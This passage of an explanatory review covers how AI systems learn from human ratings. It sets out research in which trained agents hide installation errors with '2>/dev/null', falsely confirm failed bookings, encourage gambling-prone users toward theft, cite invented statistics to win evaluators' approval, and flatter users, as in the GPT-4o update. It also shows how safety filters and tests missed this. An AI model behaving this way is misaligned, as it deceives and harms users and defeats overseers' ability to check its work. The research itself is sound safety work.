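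For example, a person who picks option A over option B 51% of the time behaves almost exactly like one who picks it 49% of the time, but the Boltzmann model assigns them opposite preferences. This mistake is minor if the person is nearly indifferent but serious if they care a great deal and choose carelessly, and their choices don't show which is true.

Some errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what an algorithm based on the Boltzmann model would learn from unlimited data:

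| How the person differs from the model | What happens to the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| Their β is different, but the same in every situation | It still ranks all policies correctly |
| They don't follow the formula, but take the best action most often in every situation and every other action sometimes | It still leads to the best policy, but may misrank the others |
| They discount future rewards at a different rate | It may lead to the wrong policy |
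| They have different beliefs about what their actions lead to | It may lead to the wrong policy |

An algorithm that assumes people always choose optimally has no such tolerance for error. The table also covers the commuter's case, where the false belief about roadworks belongs in the last row. Occasional slips are harmless, but a habit is harmful if it makes a worse action the most frequent one. The 2022 analysis tests only whether the inferred reward is exactly right in these respects, but Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount rate to give a nearly correct result.

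### Raters who see only part of what happened

False beliefs matter in RLHF too, where the observed action is a rater's choice between two outputs. If raters see everything the agent did and follow the Boltzmann model, unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where raters see only part of what the agent did, such as when it works with software in the background.

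Let s be what really happened, G(s) its true value to the rater, and o what the rater sees. The rater forms a belief about s from o and judges by the average of G under that belief, written G_obs(s). Standard RLHF then trains the agent to maximise the average of G_obs, although the rater cares about G.

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then the CUDA software package, and the rater reads the log. The agent can add "2>/dev/null" to a command, which discards its error messages. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. If the installation works half the time, attempting it openly is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 on average. Attempting it with errors hidden is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5.

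If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, they value the empty log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, so training selects it. The same would happen whenever the rater put that chance below 80%. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of this example, the agent stopped hiding errors exactly where their theory predicted.

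They call this deceptive inflation. Compared with the truly best policy, the agent's policy looks better to the rater and causes the rater to overestimate it more, where the overestimate is

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G).

The definition concerns only the effect on the rater and doesn't require any intention to deceive. In the example, the average overestimate is 0 for the open policy and 2 for the one that hides errors.

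Their second concept, overjustification, concerns the opposite error,

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

An agent overjustifies if, compared with the best policy, it reduces this underestimate but achieves less of true value. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with the installation of another package, NumPy, which by default prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent can ask for a detailed log, but the rater dislikes reading one. Suppose the installation works 90% of the time, success is worth 6, failure −4, and a detailed log of a success costs 1. The apparent values depend on how likely the rater thinks it is that silence means success:

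| Policy | True value | Apparent value if silence means success 50% of the time | Apparent value if it means success 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the default log | 5.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Install with a detailed log | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

A suspicious rater teaches the agent to write needless logs, and a trusting one teaches it to do nothing. Neither teaches it the best policy. Lang and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If the policies that look best to the rater differ from those that are best, the agent RLHF selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

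In four small simulated cases, the researchers gave the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy every time. The corrected version chose the right one in three cases, although the researchers attribute one of these to luck. It failed in the CUDA example, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors. The comparisons therefore determine only an average of the values of these two outcomes. A reward that greatly overvalues success with the errors discarded fits the feedback equally well if it undervalues ordinary success enough to keep that average the same. When no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

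### Crediting feedback to what the rater believed

Nobody can list a real person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modeling beliefs about a smaller number of features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball. If the hand was only in front of the ball but the rater believed it had grasped the ball, the rater's approval should count as evidence that they like grasping, so that training can reward real grasps.

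In the model, the true value and the rater's feedback are

G = Σ λᵢRᵢ and G_O = Σ εᵢRᵢ,

where Rᵢ is how much the rater likes feature i, λᵢ is how strongly that feature is really present, and εᵢ is how strongly the rater believes it to be present. With enough feedback and known values of ε, a developer can solve the second equation for R and use the result in the first.

Inferring what a rater values from their feedback requires the rater's beliefs to vary enough to separate the things they care about. Suppose a rater cares whether code works and whether it is readable, but always believes that readable code works and unreadable code is broken. Their feedback then reveals only the sum of the two rewards, so it can't show whether an agent that writes readable, broken code gives them most of what they want or very little of it. Feedback on one readable program that visibly crashes would separate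 the two rewards. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if no such ambiguity affects the values assigned to possible behaviour.

The developer also needs to know which features the rater cares about and how strongly each is actually present. The second requirement may be the hardest to meet. For example, if the rater can't tell whether a mathematical proof is correct, the developer needs another way to check it.

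Lang and Forré do not expect anyone to specify all this exactly. They show that a different model can replace the true one if it is complete and can express every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They tentatively suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a large AI model, where researchers have found many concepts that people can interpret. A larger set of features is more likely to include the rater's own, but determining the value of each feature then takes more varied feedback. They leave experimental tests of this proposal to future work.

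### The human simulator

Even if an AI's internal representations contain the truth, a developer still has to extract it. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this problem with a model that predicts what cameras will show after a sequence of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks good whatever is really happening. The model may represent the tampering internally, but a person who sees only the footage cannot know about it.

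Suppose the cameras guard a diamond. The developers add a reporter, a program that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on people's answers in situations simple enough for people to judge correctly. Two different reporters would answer every training question correctly. One translates what the model represents about the diamond into an answer. The other, which ARC calls the human simulator, predicts what the footage will show and answers as a person watching it would. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the first reporter answers that the diamond is gone, and the second answers that it is still there.

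The human simulator gives the wrong answer because it copies human judgement perfectly. Neither a more accurate copy of the raters nor more labels from situations they judge correctly would help. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC did not know how to obtain the translating reporter and worried that a simple search for a mapping between the AI's concepts and a person's would find the human simulator instead.

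ARC's *ELK prize results* describe one attempt to make training favour the translator. The human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state. But a human simulator could use that state to pick at random from the events that a person would consider consistent with the footage, and describe the one it picked. Its answers would then vary with the state but have no connection with what happened to the diamond. Developers could also open the vault and correctly label some cases of tampering, which would expose a reporter that relied on the footage alone. A reporter that imitated the inspectors could still pass, and would fail only when tampering fooled the inspectors too.

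## Agents that learn to mislead the people who rate them

In early work on learning from preferences, people compared video clips of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so the hand only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

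The hand had learned to get good ratings without picking up the object. An agent can get better ratings by doing better work or by making its work look better than it is, and the reward is the same either way. Over-optimisation often produces answers that score well on a reward model but a person would reject. Here people had approved the behaviour themselves, so more ratings of the same clips would only have reinforced it. The white lines worked because they gave the raters information they had lacked, but the researchers had to know about the problem before they could add the lines.

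### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

Chatbot users rate replies for free, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which makes their ratings an attractive source of reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what an agent learns from them. Collecting ratings from real users throughout training would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so they simulated the users in four settings:

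| Setting | The simulated user | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes an urge, for instance to gamble, drink or steal | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see this | Claim that the booking succeeded, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
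| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The agent was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already trained it to behave safely. The same model served as the rater, except in the advice setting, which used GPT-4o-mini. The rater took the user's point of view and scored the agent's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the agent with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), an algorithm that learns from good and bad examples without needing them in pairs. This made the agent's replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. The updated agent then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated.

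Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained agent called the plan clever and described the theft as a temporary loan. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful encouragement. This is implausible in therapy conversations, where many people would rate a hard truth more highly than encouragement. The researchers therefore split the users into two groups, using background notes that described one group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the other as independent. Only the first group rated harmful encouragement highly. Even when this group made up 2% of users, the agent learned to give its members harmful encouragement while giving everyone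 else appropriate advice.

A small calculation shows why such a small share is enough. Let q be the share of users who can be manipulated, and suppose that encouragement raises their ratings by 3 points and lowers everyone else's by 5. An agent that treats all users alike changes its average rating by

3q − 5(1 − q),

which is positive only if q is above 62.5%. An agent that can recognise the manipulable users, and encourages only them, gains 3q. That is 0.06 points at q = 2%, and it stays positive however small the group is.

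The agent could identify manipulable users without the word "gullible". In one version, half the users were manipulable and the only clue was whether they liked red or blue. The agent learned the harmful behaviour faster in this version than with the original descriptions. When the opening messages gave no clue, it relied on what users wrote later and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with manipulable users and 20% of those with the others.

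### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing safety examples into the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data.

They then used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the agent switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to talking users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini missed many of these subtler cases, even though it was shown the failed tool calls and told that hiding errors from the user was deceptive. In therapy talk and political questions, it caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the agent still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

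Standard tests often missed the change as well. The researchers ran one test for toxic language and two for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The harmful agents often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of the therapy users had been manipulable, the difference disappeared, because the tests contained nothing to trigger the behaviour. Adding safety examples to training improved the scores without making the therapy conversations much safer.

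### What simulated users can establish

These experiments used the kind of language model and training algorithm that developers use, and only the users were artificial. The results therefore support the claim that if some users reward harmful replies, and something in the conversation identifies them, this kind of training can teach a model to find and exploit them. The experiments can't show how many such users exist. Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that some features were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful step in the advice setting had a good experience afterwards.

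The condition is easier to accept in some settings than in others. The booking agent's deception doesn't depend on gullible users, because users can't see that a tool call has failed. The theory of raters with partial information predicts this kind of deception. However, a real traveller would eventually discover that there is no ticket, whereas the simulation ends after two rounds. In the therapy conversations, the ratings depend on an 8-billion-parameter model's simulation of how a dependent person would react, which nobody had compared with the reactions of such people. Some of the increase in ratings could also be simulator hacking, since the same model played both agent and rater. That would not cast doubt on the finding of harmful replies, because a different model identified them.

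### Real evaluators who approved wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish three rewards: R*, whether the answer is correct; R_human, whether a person with limited time judges it correct; and R_train, the automatic score used in training. An agent can score well on R_train with answers that people would immediately reject. They asked whether training on R_train also raises R_human without raising R*.

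The researchers used two tasks in which they could check R*. In the first, the agent answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the second, the agent wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the agent before or after RLHF.

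For the reading task, the researchers trained one agent with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from votes on a public chatbot site. The table shows the results before and after training:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
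| Reading, chatbot votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the agents' answers were correct. After training, the evaluators in the first row did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the agent got wrong both before and after training, so it doesn't simply reflect a change in which questions the agent failed.

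Before training, the agent's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. In some, the agent started by defending one option and ended by supporting the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one argument, the agent cited made-up statistics on the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator mentioned them as a reason to agree. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which many faulty programs passed.

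In the programming task, the reward came from a stand-in for a person. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This score correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's judgements (0.63). The agent never saw the evaluators' own tests, but its faulty programs often passed those too. Even a simple simulated rater can therefore teach an agent to mislead real people if it misses the same errors as they do.

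The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. On programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for at least 71% of evaluators in each of the three comparisons, so a few careless participants do not explain the results. When the researchers trained agents directly on correctness, the answers improved and the wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than RL itself, was the cause.

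Raters had only three minutes to check an argument against a passage several thousand words long, and people with more time would probably catch more errors. But the time limit isn't unrealistic, because developers collect many ratings from people who spend only a minute or so on each. A more serious limitation is that the agents had only about 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues also looked only at whether answers were correct, whereas Williams and colleagues studied users who may welcome a reply that harms them.

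### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's release of an updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 provides some evidence about such users. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI believed the user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. It did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the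 ratings.

The checks before release also relied on whether users liked the model. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did a small user trial. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. The trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, so behaviour that had earned undeserved approval in training could earn it again in testing. The same problem arises when developers test an agent with the simulated user it trained with.

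In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The episode makes it more plausible that some users reward replies that are bad for them, but it doesn't show that the model singled those users out.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF can also make a model's language more evasive. The study compared a model before and after RLHF on tests that included advice to shoppers. After training, more than 80% of the model's replies received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In the shopping test, all four kinds of misleading language the study measured became more common: empty rhetoric, literally true but misleading statements, vague qualifiers and unverified claims.

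The experiments by Williams, Wen and their colleagues used models released by 2024, with at most 27 billion parameters. GPT-4o, a leading commercial model, developed a related habit in 2025. It is less certain how far these findings apply to the models of 2026, because the effect depends on the mix of rewards as well as the model, and developers have had time to respond. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

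### Asking for the rating after the outcome

A traveller who receives a false confirmation would rate the agent very differently once at the airport. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose training agents on these later ratings without waiting for the consequences to happen. The paper appeared in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

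The main test is an online shop where a chatbot can see the features of three products and the customer can't. The method has five steps:

1. A simulated customer, who needs a particular feature, asks the chatbot for advice.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what follows from an action, simulates what the customer then discovers, such as whether the product has the required feature.
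4. The customer learns the outcome and compares the chatbot with one from another shop.
5. These comparisons train the agent, either through a reward model or directly by DPO.

Ordinary RLHF skips the third step and collects the comparison right after the conversation. In both versions, Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, and in the main experiments it also served as the world model.

Liang and colleagues explain the benefit by comparing two ways of valuing advice. Let s be the relevant facts, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and let U(s) be how well the customer's decision turns out given those facts. The two values are

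V_before = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs after the conversation, and

V_after = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the world model's beliefs.

Suppose that buying the television is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and that the true chance of 8K is 10%. If the chatbot is honest, the customer also estimates 10%, so buying appears to be worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If the chatbot claims that the television has 8K and the customer becomes 95% sure of it, buying appears to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The claim raises V_before by 1.7, but V_after is still −0.8 for a customer who buys. Not buying is worth 0, so training on V_after favours honest advice.

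The paper also proves a result about how far ahead the simulation must look. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, then cutting off the simulation after N steps changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 after 10 steps and less than 0.05 after 50. If the simulation is long enough, a rater who follows the Boltzmann model will therefore choose almost as if they had seen everything that followed. The proof covers only the length of the simulation, not errors in the simulated events.

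### Results in the three advice settings

Besides the shop, Liang and colleagues tested restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants, and every option had eight features, some of which the chatbot's data left unspecified. The researchers calculated the true utility of each decision. It is 0 if the customer chooses nothing, −1 if the choice lacks the required feature, and otherwise

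the lowest price of any suitable option / the price paid.

In one example, the customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two of the three televisions had 8K, at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying them would score 1 and 0.77 respectively. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended the third, at $1,010, and claimed it had 8K, although its resolution was unspecified. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 one.

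Across the shop tests, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chatbot trained by RL on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. True utility was −0.71, so customers would have done better to leave without buying anything. Training on hindsight ratings instead gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18. In the restaurant and course settings, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while training on hindsight ratings improved true utility.

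Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of two shop chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B. Participants had an assigned requirement, asked about features and prices, and decided whether to buy something. They rated the chatbot, and those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return their purchase.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
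|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two. The differences in the other three rows were highly significant. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility.

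The study with people covered only the shop. The participants weren't spending their own money, and the chatbot couldn't adapt to them because its answers had been generated in advance. A separate check found that the simulated customer's choice between two shops matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested. But ten is a small sample, and a simulator that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten about one time in 20.

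### Whether the AI's own predictions are enough

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model can be the AI's own and can contain errors. They reason that the errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort the predicted outcomes. When they used the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own model to simulate the outcomes, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the 70-billion-parameter world model and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

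This is encouraging, but the predictions were unusually easy. The world model only had to check a stated requirement against a product's list of features. Predicting whether a course will lead to a job, or how a patient will feel after a year on a drug, leaves much more room for error.

Errors in the world model that don't depend on the conversation can still favour the wrong decision. Suppose laptop A is actually worth 0.9 to a customer and laptop B 0.6, but the model underestimates how quickly B's battery wears out and so overrates B by 0.4. The simulated customer is then happier with B, at 1.0, than with A, at 0.9, so training favours advice that leads people to buy B.

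A wrong prediction by the world model can also bring back the incentive to mislead. The chatbot can't change the simulated outcome of buying B, but it can influence whether the customer buys it. If the model wrongly predicts a better outcome for B than for A, and an honest description would lead the customer to choose A, the chatbot gets a higher reward by exaggerating B's strengths. With an accurate world model, misleading customers increases the reward only when it leads them to a better decision. The four choices in the experiments gave the chatbot little opportunity to exploit such errors, but an agent that can recommend almost anything may find the options that its world model overrates most.

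The argument also holds only if the predictions stay separate from the conversation. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. If the world model read the chatbot's false claim that a television has 8K, it might simulate a customer enjoying 8K films, and the claim would earn a reward again. If the model being trained also predicts the outcomes, its predictions might drift towards whatever earns high ratings. If the chatbot and the world model share a false belief, the simulated outcome will seem to confirm the chatbot's advice.

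Even accurate hindsight can leave out important information about the alternatives. In most of the experiments, the customer learned only about the product they had bought. In one failure case, two dishwashers had the racks the customer needed, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, found that it had the right racks and never learned about the cheaper model. Liang and colleagues also tested full hindsight, which includes information about the other products, but outside a simulation people often can't know how the options they rejected would have turned out.

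A customer who doesn't buy a product learns nothing more about it, so this limited hindsight might not penalise an agent that talks people out of a good purchase, as Williams and colleagues' booking agent learned to do with trips. Hindsight helps even less with the political questions in their study, because a user who hears only agreement may never encounter an event that reveals what was wrong with the answer, however far ahead the simulation runs.

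## Teaching AI to care about people in simulated societies

An agent that learns from ratings has a reason to influence the people who give them. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposed training without ratings for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason about as broadly as a person. The agent would grow up in a simulated society, learn to care about the other inhabitants, and eventually gain enough power to treat them however it liked, while people outside watched what it did. The essay presents a design and arguments for it, but no new experiments.

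### The sealed world

Cannell calls the simulated world a simbox, short for simulation sandbox. The simplest would be a text adventure, in which a language model describes what happens and each agent types its actions. Later ones might resemble Minecraft, and the most advanced would look real to their inhabitants. The settings would be historical or fantastic and contain no computers. Magic would replace technology, so an agent could show its inventiveness by working out a system of spells. It could even acquire something as dangerous as a nuclear weapon without encountering ideas that might make it suspect it was in a simulation.

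Agents would normally be born and die in the simbox, and very little information would enter it. Panels of human judges would watch how an agent behaves when its choices greatly affect others, and score it for altruism. The judges could also search its memories and thoughts. Other AI models would learn to predict the judges' scores, so that they could score more agents than people have time to watch. The agents wouldn't know about the judges or receive their scores, which removes the incentive behind the misleading answers in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

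The designers would still see the scores and keep the designs that scored well. Picking the best-scoring of 1,000 designs is best-of-n sampling with designs in place of answers, so it can favour agents that merely look kind to the judges. Selecting designs this way exerts much less pressure than training an agent directly on the scores, but the pressure grows with the number of designs tried.

In the last and largest simulations, one agent would win control of its world through some powerful magic and face a choice. It could bring all the other agents back to life and give them lasting power, at the cost of its own life, or keep power for ever at the cost of theirs. The developers could then copy the other agents out of several such worlds, show them what each winner had done, and let them choose a world to return to. Cannell likens this to the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism in economics,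 which measures a decision by its effect on everybody else:

Σ [u_j(world after the decision) − u_j(world without it)],

where u_j is how much agent j values a world, and the sum leaves out the agent that decided. If the total is high, the winner has made the others better off by their own standards.

The test is weak evidence of altruism if the winner expects a reward for being good. For example, an agent that believes a god will judge it has a selfish reason to be kind. Cannell considers this a bigger problem than escape from the simbox, because belief in divine judgement has arisen in so many human cultures. He proposes that writers create worlds whose religions and philosophies attach no reward to altruism.

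### How an agent would come to value others

Cannell thinks that learning what others want is the easy part. An agent that lives among others has to predict them, so it will build models of their goals. Developers could then replace the agent's own goal with

U = Σ w_j Û_j,

where Û_j is the agent's estimate of how much agent j would value an outcome, and w_j is the weight that agent j receives. The difficulty is finding Û_j. It forms only during training, and it could be anywhere among billions of connections.

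Cannell believes that evolution solved the same problem with what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. Recognising faces is his simplest example:

1. The genome builds a crude detector into an older part of the brain. A newborn's face detector responds to little more than a smiley face.
2. A newer part of the brain learns from experience and develops many detectors of its own, including a good one for faces.
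3. The crude detector and the good one tend to fire at the same moments, so a connection forms between them.
4. Instincts that depended on the crude detector can now use the good one.

Concern for others could develop in the same way. Crude detectors for smiles, tone of voice and other signs of emotion would lead the brain to its learned model of how someone else feels. As a shortcut, AI developers could train a first generation of agents, use interpretability tools to find the circuits that represent what others want, and install a trimmed copy of those circuits as the crude detector in the next generation.

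The match can go wrong if experience during a critical period is unusual, as when a newly hatched bird imprints on a person. If everyone who cries in a simulated village is also asking for something, a detector for crying will fire as often with the agent's model of requests as with its model of sadness, and might connect to either. If it connected to requests, the agent would ignore people who are sad but don't ask for anything.

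An agent also needs a motive before it has learned anything about others. Cannell expects this to be empowerment, the drive to increase one's influence over the future. One common definition is the mutual information between an agent's actions and what it later observes. An agent that can choose among four doors to four different rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, and one in a locked cell has none. Concern for others would have to replace this drive by the end of the agent's development. Replacing it too early might stop the agent from learning before it understood others well, while replacing it too late could produce a powerful selfish agent.

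Cannell also suggests that a mature agent could aim to empower others instead of working out their exact values. He can cite an experiment on this by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), who trained agents to increase other agents' options in simple environments. Those agents had no complex learned model of the world, so the experiment did not test proxy matching.

### Byrnes on instincts and upbringing

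Steven Byrnes, who works on making brain-like AGI safe, agrees with much of this. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), he accepts that something like proxy matching is probably part of how human social instincts work. But he expects those instincts to be more complicated than Cannell does, with perhaps 30 separate innate reactions where he thinks Cannell would expect about five. He therefore thinks copying them into an AI would take a large research project.

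Byrnes also doubts that empowerment is the right goal. An AI whose goal is to maximize people's options has a reason to stop them from using those options up. If contracts enforced by software left people with more options than trust and friendship did, the AI might try to remove their wish for friendship. Cannell replies that the AI could aim to maximize people's power by a fixed date, such as 2048, and be indifferent to how they used it afterwards. It would also learn people's short-term wants directly. Byrnes agrees that a goal with a fixed date would avoid this particular problem.

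The two differ most over how much an upbringing can achieve. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes says it is tempting but mistaken to think that raising an AGI in a loving human family is enough to make it safe. His later *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that holds the innate drives. A kind family gives the learning part good examples, but what a child or an AI does with them also depends on its drives.

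*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) considers building two human-like social drives into an AGI's reward. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. By itself, this might lead a powerful AI to put everyone on a heroin drip. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to be well thought of, and in people it grows into pride in being honest or helpful. The AGI would learn from videos of people and conversations with live ones, not from simulated villagers. Byrnes calls these ideas tentative and expects that the scenario he is planning for would probably end in human extinction.

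An AGI trained in this way could still care about the wrong beings. Byrnes would use detectors for human faces and speech to direct its sympathy. If that sympathy turned out too narrow, the AGI would treat people as most people treat bacteria, and if it was too broad, the AGI might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

### Concern and reciprocity in the same village

The most serious objection to a simbox is that the agent may learn to value something that all the simulated beings share but people lack. An obvious candidate is the ability to return a favour.

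Suppose an agent can help a neighbour at a cost of 1 to itself, and the help is worth 3 to the neighbour. Nine times in ten, the neighbour later does the agent a favour, which is worth 2 to the agent and costs the neighbour 2. An agent that cares only about its own gain expects

0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8

from helping. An agent that counts everyone's gains equally values helping at 3 − 1 = 2, because the returned favour takes as much from the neighbour as it gives to the agent. Both agents therefore help every neighbour. They produce the same events, so any reward based on those events is the same for both, and judges who watch only behaviour will give them the same score.

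Now the two agents meet somebody who can't return a favor. The self-interested agent expects to lose 1 by helping, so it refuses, as it does whenever the chance of getting the favor back is below 50%. The other agent still values helping at 2, so it helps. People could be in that person's position with an AI that is far more capable than they are and needs nothing from them.

Cannell's design may encourage this mistake. He would set the weights w_j partly by how altruistic agent j is, so that selfish agents could not exploit altruistic ones. But an agent usually judges others' altruism by what they do, and an agent with nothing to give has few ways to show altruism.

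Signalling raises a similar problem. *Blog post review* (2022), a Bayesian Investor blog post about Cannell's essay, points out that human altruism mixes real concern with a drive to appear virtuous. An AI with the same mixture might offer to copy people's minds into computers and persuade them that the copies were faithful, whether or not they were. Byrnes similarly worries that an AI trained with real people can learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because how it comes across immediately affects how people react.

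In his notes, Byrnes examines the problem of unequal power through a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that the wish for approval keeps people cooperative only because others might catch and shame them, and an extremely capable AI could make sure that never happens. The optimist answers that some people take pride in being honest even when nobody could find out, and care about living up to the standards of figures who aren't there to see them. Byrnes concludes that motives of this second kind can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the AI's reward produces them in the right way. He bases his argument on everyday experience and introspection, and has not tested it on an AI.

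### Weak beings, varied worlds and inspection

The obvious remedy is to add beings to the simulation that cannot repay help, for example by making one neighbour in twenty visibly too weak to return a favour. If the agent's reward is its own gain, this makes the problem worse, because training teaches it to refuse the weak. If the reward is the total gain of everyone involved, an agent that helps everybody averages 2 per encounter, while a self-interested agent that refuses the weak averages 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. Training then favours the agent that helps everybody, but only by 0.1 per encounter. In a simbox, judges could look specifically at how each agent treats the weak, and the difference would be plain.

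Ungrateful or hostile beings would test concern further, since an agent may have learned to help in return for thanks. But the weak and ungrateful villagers are still villagers. The table shows three rules that an agent might have learned:

| Rule | Villager who can repay | Villager who can't repay | Person who can't repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help those who will return the favour | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |
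| Help anyone who looks and talks like a villager | Helps | Helps | Depends on the resemblance |
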